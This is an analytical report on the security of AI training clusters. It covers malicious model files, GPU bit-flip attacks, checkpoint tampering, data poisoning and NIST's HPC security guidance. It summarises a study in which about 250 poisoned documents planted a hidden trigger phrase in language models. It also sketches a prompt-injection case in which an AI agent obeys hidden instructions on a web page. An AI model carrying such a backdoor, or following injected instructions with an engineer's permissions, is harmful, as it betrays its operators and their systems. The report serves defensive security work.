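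Other attackers publish a plausible fake package instead of taking over a real one. In May 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found packages on PyPI that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. The code that stole information was inside a PyTorch model file, which many security tools would not have scanned for malicious code.

### Model files that run code

A model file can contain a program because PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading a malicious file can run the attacker's code with the permissions of the person or job that opened it. On a training cluster, hundreds of nodes may load the same checkpoint at once.

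Guo and Tomlinson point out that the cost of training encourages developers to use models and datasets made by others. They report a significant increase in incidents involving malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

The safetensors format removes the danger that loading a weights file will run malicious code. The file begins with a list of the model's arrays, giving each one's name, number format, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. A loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to run.

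PyTorch also has a restricted loader for pickle files, which became the default in version 2.6 in January 2025. That April, its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code despite the restriction. A file format that can't contain instructions is safer than a loader that tries to block harmful ones. But a training checkpoint also holds settings and the run's position in the data, and many training programs still use pickle to store at least some of that.

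Developers have several ways to control outside software, and each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions with recorded hashes | A substituted package or an unexpected update | A version that was already malicious when the developer chose it |
| An internal store of approved packages | Confusion between public and private names | Malicious code that the reviewers overlooked |
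| Signatures and signed build records | A release by someone outside the project | An attacker who controls the build process or a maintainer's account |
| Safetensors files | Code that runs when the weights load | Altered weights; separate program files that come with the model |

The first malicious Ultralytics releases came with valid build records because the project's real build process had produced them. Pinning dependencies to specific versions would have worked better than checking those records, and it did protect LiteLLM users who had stayed on an earlier release. However, pinning also delays security fixes until somebody approves them. A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary updates by a few days, since other users often discover a malicious release within hours, and to review urgent fixes individually.

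### Chips that give wrong answers

Even when a run uses the right code, defective chips can make errors without reporting them, a problem called silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. The errors are hard to find because a bad chip may fail only at certain temperatures or on certain numbers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one of the few public figures on how often silent data corruption interrupts training. During 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. At the same rate per GPU, Upstage's 504 GPUs would have one in about 290 days. Google's first technical report on its Gemini models (2023) similarly estimated that silent data corruption affected training every week or two.

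Both figures probably understate the problem because they exclude errors that went undetected. The undetected errors may also be the less harmful ones. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues compared training on healthy nodes with training on nodes known to corrupt data silently. The errors usually changed the gradients only slightly, but the models ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy nodes, and the training loss spiked in some fine-tuning runs.

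Google's engineers looked for faulty chips by running test programs on idle machines and by using deterministic replay, which repeats a calculation under identical conditions and compares the results. Replay requires programming thousands of processors to add numbers in a fixed order. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which engineers can't tell apart from a small hardware error.

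Software can also check a calculation while the run continues. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, *C* = *AB*. If **1** is a row of ones, multiplying it by a matrix adds up each column, and a correct result satisfies

**1***C* = (**1***A*)*B*

Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ steps, while checking the result takes only a few times *n*², so the check adds little arithmetic for large matrices. However, the chip must read the data again, which takes time. The check must also tolerate rounding differences, which are large in the low-precision number formats that AI training uses, so it can miss small errors.

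These methods are designed to catch accidental hardware faults, but an attacker who controls a node can falsify both the calculation and its check. Comparing the result with another node's makes tampering harder to hide, unless the attacker controls that node too.

### GPUHammer

An attacker can also cause memory errors deliberately. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so frequently that charge leaks from the rows beside them and some of their bits flip. Chips defend against this by tracking heavily used rows and refreshing the neighbouring rows early.

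In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, rather than a GPU built into a phone's processor. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The memory's tracker appeared to follow no more than 16 rows in each bank, so they overwhelmed it by accessing more rows than that. They tested four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip. They found none on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

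Researchers attacked five image-recognition models by flipping bits in their weights. In the worst case, one flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.02%. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits form the exponent that sets the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips they tried hit that bit, and the other two changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

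The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, error correction to be off, and the GPU's memory manager to reassign the attacker's freed memory directly to the victim. Nvidia's MIG feature would have prevented it by keeping the two users' data in different memory banks.

The attacked models were also already trained and answering queries. If a weight grew by a factor of 65,536 during training, the model's error would probably jump noticeably, and the engineers would go back to a checkpoint. GPUHammer would therefore be better for disrupting a training run than for secretly changing what a model learns. An attacker would need to choose which bits to flip to make a subtle change, but the eight flips in this experiment occurred wherever the chip was weak.

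### Error correction and GPUThor

The standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On the A6000, ECC can repair one wrong bit in each small block and detect two. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar reported that it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of memory. Despite this modest overhead, ECC is off by default on the A6000, and some cloud services let customers disable it.

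Other researchers soon used bit flips to take over whole machines. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that corrupted the tables recording which memory a GPU program may use. The attacker could then read and write the host computer's main memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a third attack, GPUBreach, combined the same kind of corruption with bugs in Nvidia's driver to gain root access. An attacker with root access to a training node can change any weight directly, without relying on bit flips.

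ECC stopped all of these attacks, but it did not stop *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which accesses the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that occupy the tracker. On an A6000 with ECC off, it caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and some blocks had two or three wrong bits at once as a result.

Two wrong bits in one block made the GPU stop, which happened about once an hour on an A6000 with ECC on. Three wrong bits could look like a single error, so ECC changed a fourth, correct bit and the program continued with corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to gain root access to the host. They spent four days searching for suitable bits, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes.

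The same attack can make sabotage look like ordinary wear. The A6000 replaces a damaged row of memory with a spare, and each bank has eight spares. After 18 hours of hammering, one bank had used all of them and the GPU reported a failure that would qualify it for replacement by Nvidia, so an operator might reasonably have returned it as defective.

These results apply only indirectly to large training clusters. GPUThor worked on four workstation GPU models from one generation, all with GDDR6, and produced no bit flips on the newer or HBM-based GPUs the team tried. The team did not test HBM3, which recent training accelerators use. HBM3 has additional error correction inside the memory, but Lin and colleagues think it could still fail when several bits flip together. The danger is more immediate for workstation GPUs that researchers share for experiments.

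Nvidia advises operators to keep ECC on but not to rely on it alone, and OSG (2026) passed this advice on to research centres in August. Operators should also turn on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. The IOMMU blocked only one of GPUThor's two routes to root access. Monitoring is also limited because the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

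### Altered checkpoints

Changing a file is usually easier than flipping a bit in memory. The training job needs write access to its checkpoints, so anyone who controls the job's account can replace them. Storage administrators can also replace them, as can an intruder with root access to a machine that mounts the file system.

Hashes reveal such changes. When the job saves a checkpoint, each node can hash its own part, and a separate service can sign the list of hashes and store it where the training account can't change it. Before loading the checkpoint, the nodes recalculate the hashes and check them against the list. Upstage's checkpoints were roughly 1 TB each, or about 17 GB per node across 60 nodes. At a hypothetical 1 GB per second, hashing would take about 17 seconds every two and a quarter hours.

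Keeping the list of hashes separate from the checkpoints is essential, because an intruder who can change both a checkpoint and its hash can make them match. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the job saved it. If someone corrupted the weights in memory before the save, the signing service would still sign the hash of the bad checkpoint.

Access histories provide some of the information that hashes don't. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording who used each version of the data and models, to trace where they came from and to detect unusual behaviour. If a checkpoint changed when no job was running, the record gives investigators an account and a machine to start from. But if the intruder acted through the training job itself, the entry will look like all the others.

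### Small changes to training data

Guo and Tomlinson also want operators to track data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Logs can cover most of that path, but they cannot show how a particular document influenced the weights. Each training step combines the gradients from many documents and adjusts weights that earlier documents have already changed, so the finished model has no separate part that an investigator could attribute to one document.

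An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a hidden trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in their input. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

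The study undermines the assumption that a larger dataset weakens the effect of poisoned documents. However, producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a much larger model something more complicated.

Manual review is unlikely to find so few documents. If a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a team that reads a million documents chosen at random has only a 22% chance of finding even one, and would still have to recognise it. Poisoning is also hard to detect by testing the finished model, because the model behaves normally until someone types the trigger.

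Hashes catch changes made after the developer approved the data, but much training data comes from the open web and may have been poisoned before approval. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed a related weakness. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. The team estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. Checking images against published hashes of the originals would expose the substitution, but it would also reject images that had only been resized.

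The best protection against data poisoning is to control the data before training starts. A developer can record where each document came from, limit how much any one source contributes, and require a second person to approve changes to the final dataset. It should also keep the exact training data and a record of the order in which it was used. If somebody later discovers a poisoned source, the developer can at least identify the checkpoints saved before the model trained on it.

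### Recovering from failures

Availability becomes harder to maintain as a cluster grows, because one failed node can stop the whole run. Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days amount to one every 3.1 hours. If every interruption had been a server failure, each of the cluster's 2,048 eight-GPU servers would have failed about once every nine months on average.

Checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, but saving them takes time too. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

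*T* ≈ √(2*CM*)

where *C* is the time training stops for each save and *M* is the average time between failures. With a failure every 186 minutes and a hypothetical pause of one minute, the best interval is about 19 minutes. A failure then costs about ten minutes of repeated work on average, plus the time to restart. Upstage saved much less often, so a failure would have cost it a little over an hour on average, plus about half an hour to load the checkpoint.

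Guo and Tomlinson describe a faster method called dynamic replay. If a node fails in the middle of a step, the surviving nodes recalculate only the lost work, such as a few small batches of data or some layers of the model. The run loses part of one step instead of everything since the last checkpoint. This works only if the surviving nodes can still get the failed node's share of the weights, for example from another group of nodes that holds the same share. Operators also need spare nodes, or the cluster gets smaller with each failure.

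Replay and checkpoint recovery were both designed for accidental faults, and an attacker can exploit them. Replay continues from what is in the surviving nodes' memory, even if someone has corrupted the weights there. Checkpoints are riskier because an intruder who has altered one may only need to crash a node to make the whole cluster load it. If the file uses pickle, loading it could also run the intruder's code on every node.

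A developer can recover from an ordinary crash by loading the newest intact checkpoint, but recovering from tampering requires the newest one from before the intruder arrived, which may be much older. If Reflection had discovered on day 20 of Beam's first stage that someone had altered the run on day 12, going back would have discarded about 1.2 million GPU-hours. The older checkpoint also might not exist. Guo and colleagues note that some sites automatically delete old files from their parallel file systems, so a developer should regularly copy some checkpoints to storage that the training account can't write to.

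Replay can help engineers decide which checkpoints to trust. They load an early checkpoint on clean machines, train with the recorded data and code up to the step where the job saved the next checkpoint, and compare the result with that saved checkpoint. If the run is fully deterministic and the two match exactly, nobody tampered with the weights in between, provided that the early checkpoint, data and code were sound. For Upstage, each test would have used the cluster for about two and a quarter hours, so checking a few suspicious intervals would be practical, but checking all 523 checkpoints would mean repeating the entire run.

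## What US federal guidance asks of HPC systems

Federal law requires US government agencies to protect their computers according to standards that NIST writes, while private developers largely choose their own safeguards. NIST wrote those standards mainly with ordinary information systems in mind and has since adapted them to HPC clusters.

### From a statute to a cluster

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency responsible for securing its own systems and those that contractors run on its behalf, including systems at most of the national laboratories. NIST writes the minimum requirements. National security systems, such as classified supercomputers for nuclear weapons work, are exempt from these requirements unless the officials in charge of those systems approve them.

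SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of about a thousand security controls, each a single safeguard with a code. In AC-2(5), for example, AC stands for access control, 2 is the control for managing accounts, and 5 is an addition about logging out idle users. No agency needs the whole catalogue, so SP 800-53B selects three standard sets, called baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact.

An agency chooses a baseline by judging how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Limited harm means low impact, serious harm means moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm means high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline for the whole system. A cluster that holds only public weather data would rate low for confidentiality, but if an outage would do serious harm to forecasting, the system as a whole would rate at least moderate. The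 moderate baseline has 287 controls, according to Guo and colleagues' draft overlay, and the high baseline has 370, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*.

Agencies may adjust a baseline to suit their systems, and an overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments for one kind of system. Without an overlay, each supercomputing centre has to justify its exceptions to its own assessors. In his 2024 talk, Guo complained that institutions often worked in silos and couldn't share some information because it was sensitive.

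NIST's HPC guidance is voluntary for private operators, but a company that rents accelerators to a federal agency could be contractually required to follow parts of it. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, contractors have to implement SP 800-53 under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for agencies.

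### SP 800-223: the threats in each zone

SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) is a conceptual guide and explicitly not a checklist. It is meant to give sites with very different machines a common vocabulary for discussing security. That vocabulary includes the four zones, each with its own threats.

| Zone | Main threats | Suggested responses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Password guessing, stolen sessions, floods of traffic, attacks on web portals, malicious downloads | Multi-factor authentication; ordinary server security tools |
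| Management | Takeover of privileged services such as the scheduler; attempts by users to log in | A separate network and an extra login check for administrators |
| Computing | Side channels, container escapes, faulty user programs, jobs unrelated to the site's mission | Cleaning nodes between jobs; limits on what a container may do |
| Data storage | Deleted, corrupted or false data; careless handling by users; disk failure | Encryption for each user or group; hashes; read-only files |

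Some of these threats are easy to overlook. A file's name, size and author can reveal sensitive information even if nobody can open the file. Sites also tend to spend their whole budget on the fastest machine they can afford, with no spare, so an attacker or an accident can more easily halt their work.

SP 800-223 makes few firm recommendations. The strongest are to use several physical networks, to clean compute nodes between jobs, and to encrypt data separately for each user or group where possible. As with encrypted checkpoints, this encryption protects the data only until a job decrypts it.

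Sites that want a checklist can use a Security Technical Implementation Guide, a list of required settings for one product. Most of these guides cover ordinary servers and desktops, but the Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency on a guide for TOSS 4, an operating system for HPC clusters. Guo and colleagues favor a more general set of guides, because one guide can't cover all the components of a cluster.

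### How NIST made the overlay

Seventeen people wrote SP 800-234. Six came from the Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories. Two each came from NIST, the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, and one each from the Ohio Supercomputer Center and the universities of Arkansas and Florida. None was listed as working for an AI developer. Their affiliations gave them access to practical knowledge of which office rules fail on a cluster. Many of their institutions also have to meet the rules, which gives them an interest in keeping the rules workable.

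NIST released the draft on 1 May 2025 and later extended the comment period to 4 August, according to its web page *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2017), which it keeps up to date. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), followed a year after the draft. Its abstract gives the same moderate baseline and number of tailored controls (60) as the draft. It now mentions simulation before AI training, reversing the draft's order, and names the intended readers, including compliance officers and system administrators.

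The count of 287 baseline controls and the rules described below come from the draft, so the final wording may differ. The draft sorts the tailored controls into 14 groups.

| Group | Controls | Example of a change or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access | 4 | Separate routes for users and administrators |
| Logging | 6 | Less detail where jobs run |
| User sessions | 4 | No logout during a running job |
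| Backup | 4 | Temporary storage may go without backup |
| Network connections | 4 | Internal traffic may stay unencrypted |
| Identification and authentication | 5 | One multi-factor check at entry may be enough |
| Emergency handling | 2 | Emergency power for compute nodes is optional |
| User-developed software | 6 | An approved-program list may be impractical |
| Performance and scalability | 7 | Fewer repeated scans |
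| Inapplicable to HPC | 2 | Conferencing equipment |
| Shared accelerators | 1 | Clear a GPU's memory between users |
| Training and tailoring | 4 | Assessors should know HPC systems |
| Management and maintenance | 8 | Long jobs may outlast the deadline for updates |
| Access to HPC | 4 | Use data transfer nodes in preference to portable drives |

These add up to 61 because they include AC-10, the limit on simultaneous sessions, which is not in the moderate baseline. AC-10 brings the overlay to 288 controls, and the other 227 apply exactly as they would in an office.

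The changes to these 61 controls are also milder than they may seem, because only 24 come with supplemental guidance on how to apply them. The other 37 have a discussion that explains how the control relates to a cluster but usually leaves the decision to the site.

Some of the tailoring mainly saves money rather than time. Guo and colleagues accept that a second machine at another location often costs too much, and suggest an agreement with a similar institution or a cloud provider instead. They advise sites to back up configuration files and critical project data first, and to train users to copy their results to an archive promptly. Users could still lose all the work they had not yet copied if an attacker destroyed the temporary storage.

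### More logging for administrators, less for jobs

Under AU-2, an organisation decides which events its systems must log. AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended and who was involved. Federal agencies must also follow a 2021 memorandum on logging from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

On a cluster, a single action can produce thousands of log records. If a job starts on 1,000 nodes, every node may log the same event, and collecting all those records can slow the machine. The volume can also rise suddenly, and Guo and colleagues warn that an overflowing log system may set off further failures. Diskless nodes are especially vulnerable because they cannot store records locally while the central logging service is down.

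Sites may therefore remove duplicates and log fewer kinds of events if they can tolerate the risk. The draft follows advice from CISA in ranking the zones by how much detail they need:

1. Management
2. Access
3. Data storage
4. Computing

Guo and colleagues are more reluctant to cut records of administrators using their privileges, since losing those may be more dangerous than losing other records.

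This order works well against an intruder who logs in from outside and tries to take over the scheduler, but less well against someone whose ordinary account can already open valuable files. That person's login looks normal, and most evidence of what they copied is in the data storage and computing zones, where the site may keep the least detail.

Neither NIST publication gives a figure for how much logging slows a cluster. Upstage's cluster kept its GPUs almost fully busy while running hardware monitoring, which suggests that a site can do some logging on its compute nodes without slowing jobs much. However, a record of every file a job opens would be far larger than a set of hardware readings.

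### Encryption stops at the access zone

SC-8 requires an organisation to protect data that it sends over a network, and SC-8(1) requires it to use cryptography for this.

Guo and colleagues keep the requirement to encrypt external connections, including those from the organisation's own offices to the access zone. Inside the cluster, they let a site rely on private networks instead, though they think better hardware and software could make internal encryption feasible later.

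Published measurements suggest that the slowdown from encryption depends heavily on the software and the job. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2019), Naser, Gavahi and colleagues encrypted the messages that parallel processes send each other. The four encryption libraries they tested differed drastically in speed. Even the fastest could greatly slow a single exchange over InfiniBand, but the researchers thought the overall slowdown might not be prohibitive, because many exchanges can happen at once. In newer tests by Asad and Grunseid, encrypting traffic among eight B200 GPUs slowed training by 10–13%.

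A site with medical records might accept a 10% slowdown from internal encryption, while a site with public climate data probably would not. The draft allows either choice but includes no test for deciding when internal encryption has become practical.

### Malware scans on petabytes of storage

SI-3 requires protection against malicious code where data enters or leaves a system. This protection includes periodic scans of the whole system and real-time scans of files from outside.

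Periodic scans are impractical on a large cluster. If a site could spare 5 GB per second for scanning, reading a 10-petabyte file system once would take about 23 days, and users would have changed many of the files by then. The load is heavier if several nodes mount the same file system and each scans it separately.

Guo and colleagues consider real-time scanning of running processes the most effective approach, but let a site tailor the control if scanning slows the machine or endangers the site's mission. They also rely on malware protection on users' own computers, which the organisation should require, to scan data before it reaches the cluster. SP 800-223 also suggests scanning files when they are written and again, in batches, when they are read.

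Scanning on users' computers misses the data and code that users sometimes download directly to the cluster. A Python package installed from a login node never passes through the researcher's laptop, so a scanner there would not have caught the fake PyTorch component of 2022 if it was installed that way.

Network inspection poses the same conflict, since a firewall that examines every packet slows large transfers. Under AC-4, a site may copy the traffic, inspect the copy and let the original continue at full speed. The inspection can then raise an alarm, but only after some of the data has gone through.

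### Scanning for known flaws and installing updates

RA-5 requires an organisation to scan its systems regularly for known vulnerabilities, such as missing security updates. These scans can slow jobs running on a cluster, but many of them are unnecessary because so many nodes are identical. According to Guo and colleagues, scanning one node from each identical set may be enough, and a site with diskless nodes can scan a single copy of their system image.

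This shortcut is safe only if the nodes are identical. SP 800-223 describes automatic checks that regularly compare each node with its intended configuration, and a site needs something similar to justify scanning only one node. Scanning an image also misses the firmware, so the image could be fully up to date while some nodes have management controllers with known flaws.

Fixing a flaw is often harder than finding it. SI-2 requires an organisation to install security updates within a period it sets. A job may run longer than that period, and makers of specialised hardware may be slow to supply an update. Few sites can afford a test system as large as the real one, so a fault that appears only across thousands of nodes may first show up during users' work.

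Guo and colleagues note that long jobs in the computing and storage zones require "special handling", but they don't describe it. Operators can update nodes in small groups as jobs finish, or switch off the vulnerable function until the job ends, if the job can run without it. Agencies that do either must still follow other federal orders. After CISA listed the flaw in AMI's management controllers in June 2025, agencies had three weeks to act, even if they had longer jobs running.

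Some updates also slow the machine for as long as they are installed. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of patches for two processor flaws that let programs read memory they shouldn't have access to. Real applications lost 2–3% of their speed on one node and 5–11% on several. At a 10% loss, a 1,000-node cluster does the work of 900 nodes. Those were early patches for older processors, so the figures don't predict how much a typical update slows a machine today, but slowdowns like these are why administrators test an update's effect on speed as well as its safety.

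### Software that users bring with them

Under CM-11, an organisation sets rules for the software that users install and checks that users follow them. A related control, CM-7(5), is stricter and permits only programs on an approved list.

HPC users write and recompile programs constantly, so administrators could never keep such a list up to date. The draft lets users install what their work requires in their own part of the file system, provided it runs without special privileges and they control who else can use it. Users should not install software in the default path, where the system looks for everyone's commands, unless the organisation's policy allows it, because a malicious program there could run under hundreds of accounts. Ordinary user software does not belong in the management and data storage zones.

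The same distinction applies to SI-7, the control on detecting unauthorised changes to software. In the draft, it covers only system software and firmware, so a site doesn't have to check the packages in a user's own directory for tampering. This is reasonable, since administrators can't know what a researcher's program is supposed to contain, but it means that neither an approved list nor an integrity check will stop a tampered package there. The site depends on isolation to limit the damage.

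### What the overlay leaves open

Each site chooses most of the numbers in the overlay, including the deadline for installing updates, how long to keep logs and how many sessions a user may have at once. One site could install updates within a week and another within six months, and both could claim to follow the overlay. This flexibility is useful because clusters differ so much, but it makes a claim of compliance hard to interpret without the site's own figures.

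Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's introduction that a system that supports multi-tenancy may need a further overlay of its own, but they don't define multi-tenancy there. SP 800-223 describes the computing zone as shared by "multiple users or tenants" and treats attacks on that sharing as a major threat. If the remark about a further overlay covers every cluster with more than one group of users, it applies to most clusters. It more likely refers to machines that serve separate organisations, which would include commercial clouds and national facilities such as Isambard-AI. So far, the only control in the draft's group on shared accelerators is SC-4, which covers clearing their memory.

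The moderate baseline may also be too low for some clusters. The high baseline contains 83 more controls, including AC-2(12), which requires an organisation to monitor accounts for unusual use. Such monitoring could catch a thief using an employee's password. A site can add this control alone, as Guo and colleagues did with AC-10, but the overlay doesn't include it.

The draft's exclusion of SC-18, the control on mobile code, looks doubtful. The draft says the control doesn't apply to HPC because clusters rarely use such code. Mobile code includes programs that a system downloads and runs automatically, such as the JavaScript in web pages. Many HPC systems now have web portals, as SP 800-223 notes, so their operators should probably keep the control.

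### Evidence on adoption and cost

Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that the HPC community had received the overlay well, but they offered no survey or list of sites that use it, and Guo is the overlay's first author. NIST has promoted the overlay. At the SC25 supercomputing conference in 2025, Guo, Lee and colleagues held a panel on the draft, *NIST 800-234*, with a speaker from Amazon's cloud business. The panel shows interest in the draft but is not evidence that anyone changed how they ran a cluster.

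The final version was only five months old in October 2026, so a lack of adoption figures is weak evidence about its merits. Agencies have to tailor their controls, document the result and have it assessed, which can easily take longer than five months.

There also appears to be no published estimate of how much staff time or computing capacity a site needs to follow the overlay. SP 800-223 advises operators to measure how much each security tool slows their system and then decide whether the slowdown is acceptable. The studies of encryption and processor patches show that such measurements are possible, but each covers one safeguard on particular hardware. A centre has to run its own tests to learn how logging, scanning and encryption together affect its jobs.

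## How far the HPC guidance carries over to frontier AI compute

NIST's overlay adapts federal security rules to shared scientific machines. The clusters that train frontier models descend from those machines, so it seems natural to apply the overlay to them too. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. Frontier AI clusters resemble HPC systems in how people build and use them.
2. They face similar threats.
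3. The moderate baseline, on which the overlay builds, is strong enough for them.
4. The guidance reaches the companies that run them.

The remedy depends on which premise fails. If the guidance were sound but applied to nobody, a law or a contract could fix that without changing the controls. If the systems or the attackers were very different, NIST would have to rewrite the controls, and a law imposing the existing ones could give false confidence.

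### Are the systems alike?

Guo and Tomlinson examine this premise in draft SP 800-239, a joint effort by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They keep the four zones of an HPC system and compare what HPC systems and AI data centres put in each. Some of the differences would change how an operator applies the overlay.

| Part | Typical HPC system | AI data centre | Likely effect on security |
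|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | On some nodes or most, often of one type | Densely packed, of many types, including custom chips | More firmware and drivers to check; each type needs its own method of clearing memory |
| Scheduler | Usually Slurm | Slurm or, increasingly, Kubernetes | Containers and service accounts need permissions, as well as people |
| Main storage | Parallel file system | Object storage, with file systems and databases alongside | Access depends more on secret keys than on user IDs |
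| Entry points | Logins, web portals, file transfers | The same, plus an AI gateway | Customers can send requests to a model |
| Location | Usually one site | Sometimes several sites training one model | Traffic between nodes leaves the building |

Guo and colleagues want users to reach their data through a software interface without logging in to the storage servers. This rule still makes sense with object storage, but a program usually presents an access key with each request, and a stolen key works from any machine that can reach the store. The operator must therefore control who holds the keys and which networks can reach the store. The draft overlay has no HPC-specific advice on either.

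The AI gateway has no real equivalent on a scientific machine. It receives requests from customers' programs, sends each one to a suitable server, counts the tokens used, limits each customer's request rate and filters out forbidden content. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the usual authorisation checks are often inadequate at the gateway. Customers can ask for almost anything in a free-text prompt, so permissions are much harder to divide up than on an ordinary web service, where the owner can decide who may call each function on a fixed list.

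A cluster used only for training has no customers and needs no public gateway. Several other differences from HPC also come from serving models, including the databases a model retrieves documents from while it answers. Training clusters therefore resemble HPC more closely than AI data centres in general do. The resemblance is incomplete because reinforcement learning runs inference servers as part of training, and Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may sit in the computing zone to serve AI agents.

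Frontier AI clusters differ from traditional supercomputers in scale, but this is a difference of degree. Guo and Tomlinson write that new AI data centres can be far larger than the most powerful traditional supercomputers and that their hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. The larger scale makes the overlay's emphasis on performance more relevant, since a safeguard that slows every node wastes more computing time on a larger machine. The frequent failures also make attacks harder to spot.

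How well the guidance carries over may depend more on who uses the cluster than on its hardware. Many of the overlay's exceptions depend on conditions at research centres, where hundreds of unrelated scientists bring their own programs. Guo and colleagues think a list of approved software may be impractical for that reason. A frontier developer employs nearly everyone who uses its cluster, and a large training run executes much the same code for weeks. The developer could reasonably keep an approved list for the training nodes and let researchers try new code elsewhere. Applying the exception to the training nodes would make the cluster less secure without a good reason.

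### Are the threats alike?

Guo and Tomlinson think many HPC threats remain relevant and that AI data centres add new ones. They discuss threats and challenges under 14 headings. Some, such as container escapes and side channels between users, also appear in SP 800-223. Others, such as altered firmware and silent data corruption, can affect any large machine, but AI data centres have more of the parts in which these problems occur.

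Attacks through a model's input are new. Guo and Tomlinson describe four:

- In distillation, an attacker collects a model's answers and trains an imitation on them.
- In ontology discovery, the attacker uses repeated queries to map the categories and capabilities a model has, in preparation for a more precise attack.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker varies the input and watches how the output changes, looking for inputs that get past the safeguards or cause mistakes.
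- In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, so that it ignores its original ones.

The first three mainly threaten models that outsiders can query. Prompt injection can also reach a training cluster. Suppose an engineer uses an AI agent to fix a data-loading fault, and the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions. If the agent follows them, it acts with whatever permissions the engineer gave it. The overlay's rules on accounts and least privilege would limit the damage, but Guo and colleagues wrote them with human users in mind.

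Some denial-of-service threats matter less for frontier training. An attacker can flood a model with requests that take a lot of computing to answer, or cut off the live data stream a model is learning from. Guo and Tomlinson's example of continuous learning is fraud detection. Reflection copied its prepared text to storage beside the cluster before training Beam, so an interrupted stream would not have stopped that run.

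Training across several sites is a more serious problem because the draft overlay was written with a single machine in mind. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre to train one model across them. Attackers could intercept or alter traffic on such links. The overlay requires encryption for external connections but accepts that it may be impractical inside the cluster's boundary. An operator who drew one boundary around two sites 500 kilometres apart could read this as permission to send gradients between them unencrypted. Guo and colleagues presumably did not intend that, since they suggest private networks as the substitute for encryption.

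The overlay lets long jobs run past an organisation's deadline for updates, and this exception becomes riskier as attackers need less time to exploit flaws. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use by attackers has fallen by "more than 1,000" (presumably days, though they omit the unit) since 2018. They also expect AI to make attacks cheaper and faster to develop.

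The HPC guidance therefore carries over to much of what could go wrong inside a training cluster. It carries over least well to models that outsiders can query, AI agents with their own permissions, and links between sites.

### What the draft proposes

Guo and Tomlinson group their suggested solutions under six headings, in a list they say is not comprehensive: stronger protection of the access zone, more monitoring, zero trust combined with hardware security, human approval of critical actions, workflows that survive faults, and security built in from the start of a data centre's design. Most of these are aims rather than controls an assessor could check.

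Guo and Tomlinson's advice on logging conflicts with the overlay's. In the overlay, Guo and colleagues give the data storage and computing zones the lowest priority for detailed logs, to protect performance. Guo and Tomlinson want automated, real-time logging at every point where the system touches data. Their approach is better for a frontier developer because the most valuable files are in those two zones. But they also want the logging not to slow the machine, and they don't explain how to achieve that.

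Guo and Tomlinson mention in a single sentence that some high-security AI data centres can restrict the rate at which data enters and leaves, but they suggest no figure and don't connect the limit to model size. They also list training across sites as a threat, but none of their six headings covers the links between sites.

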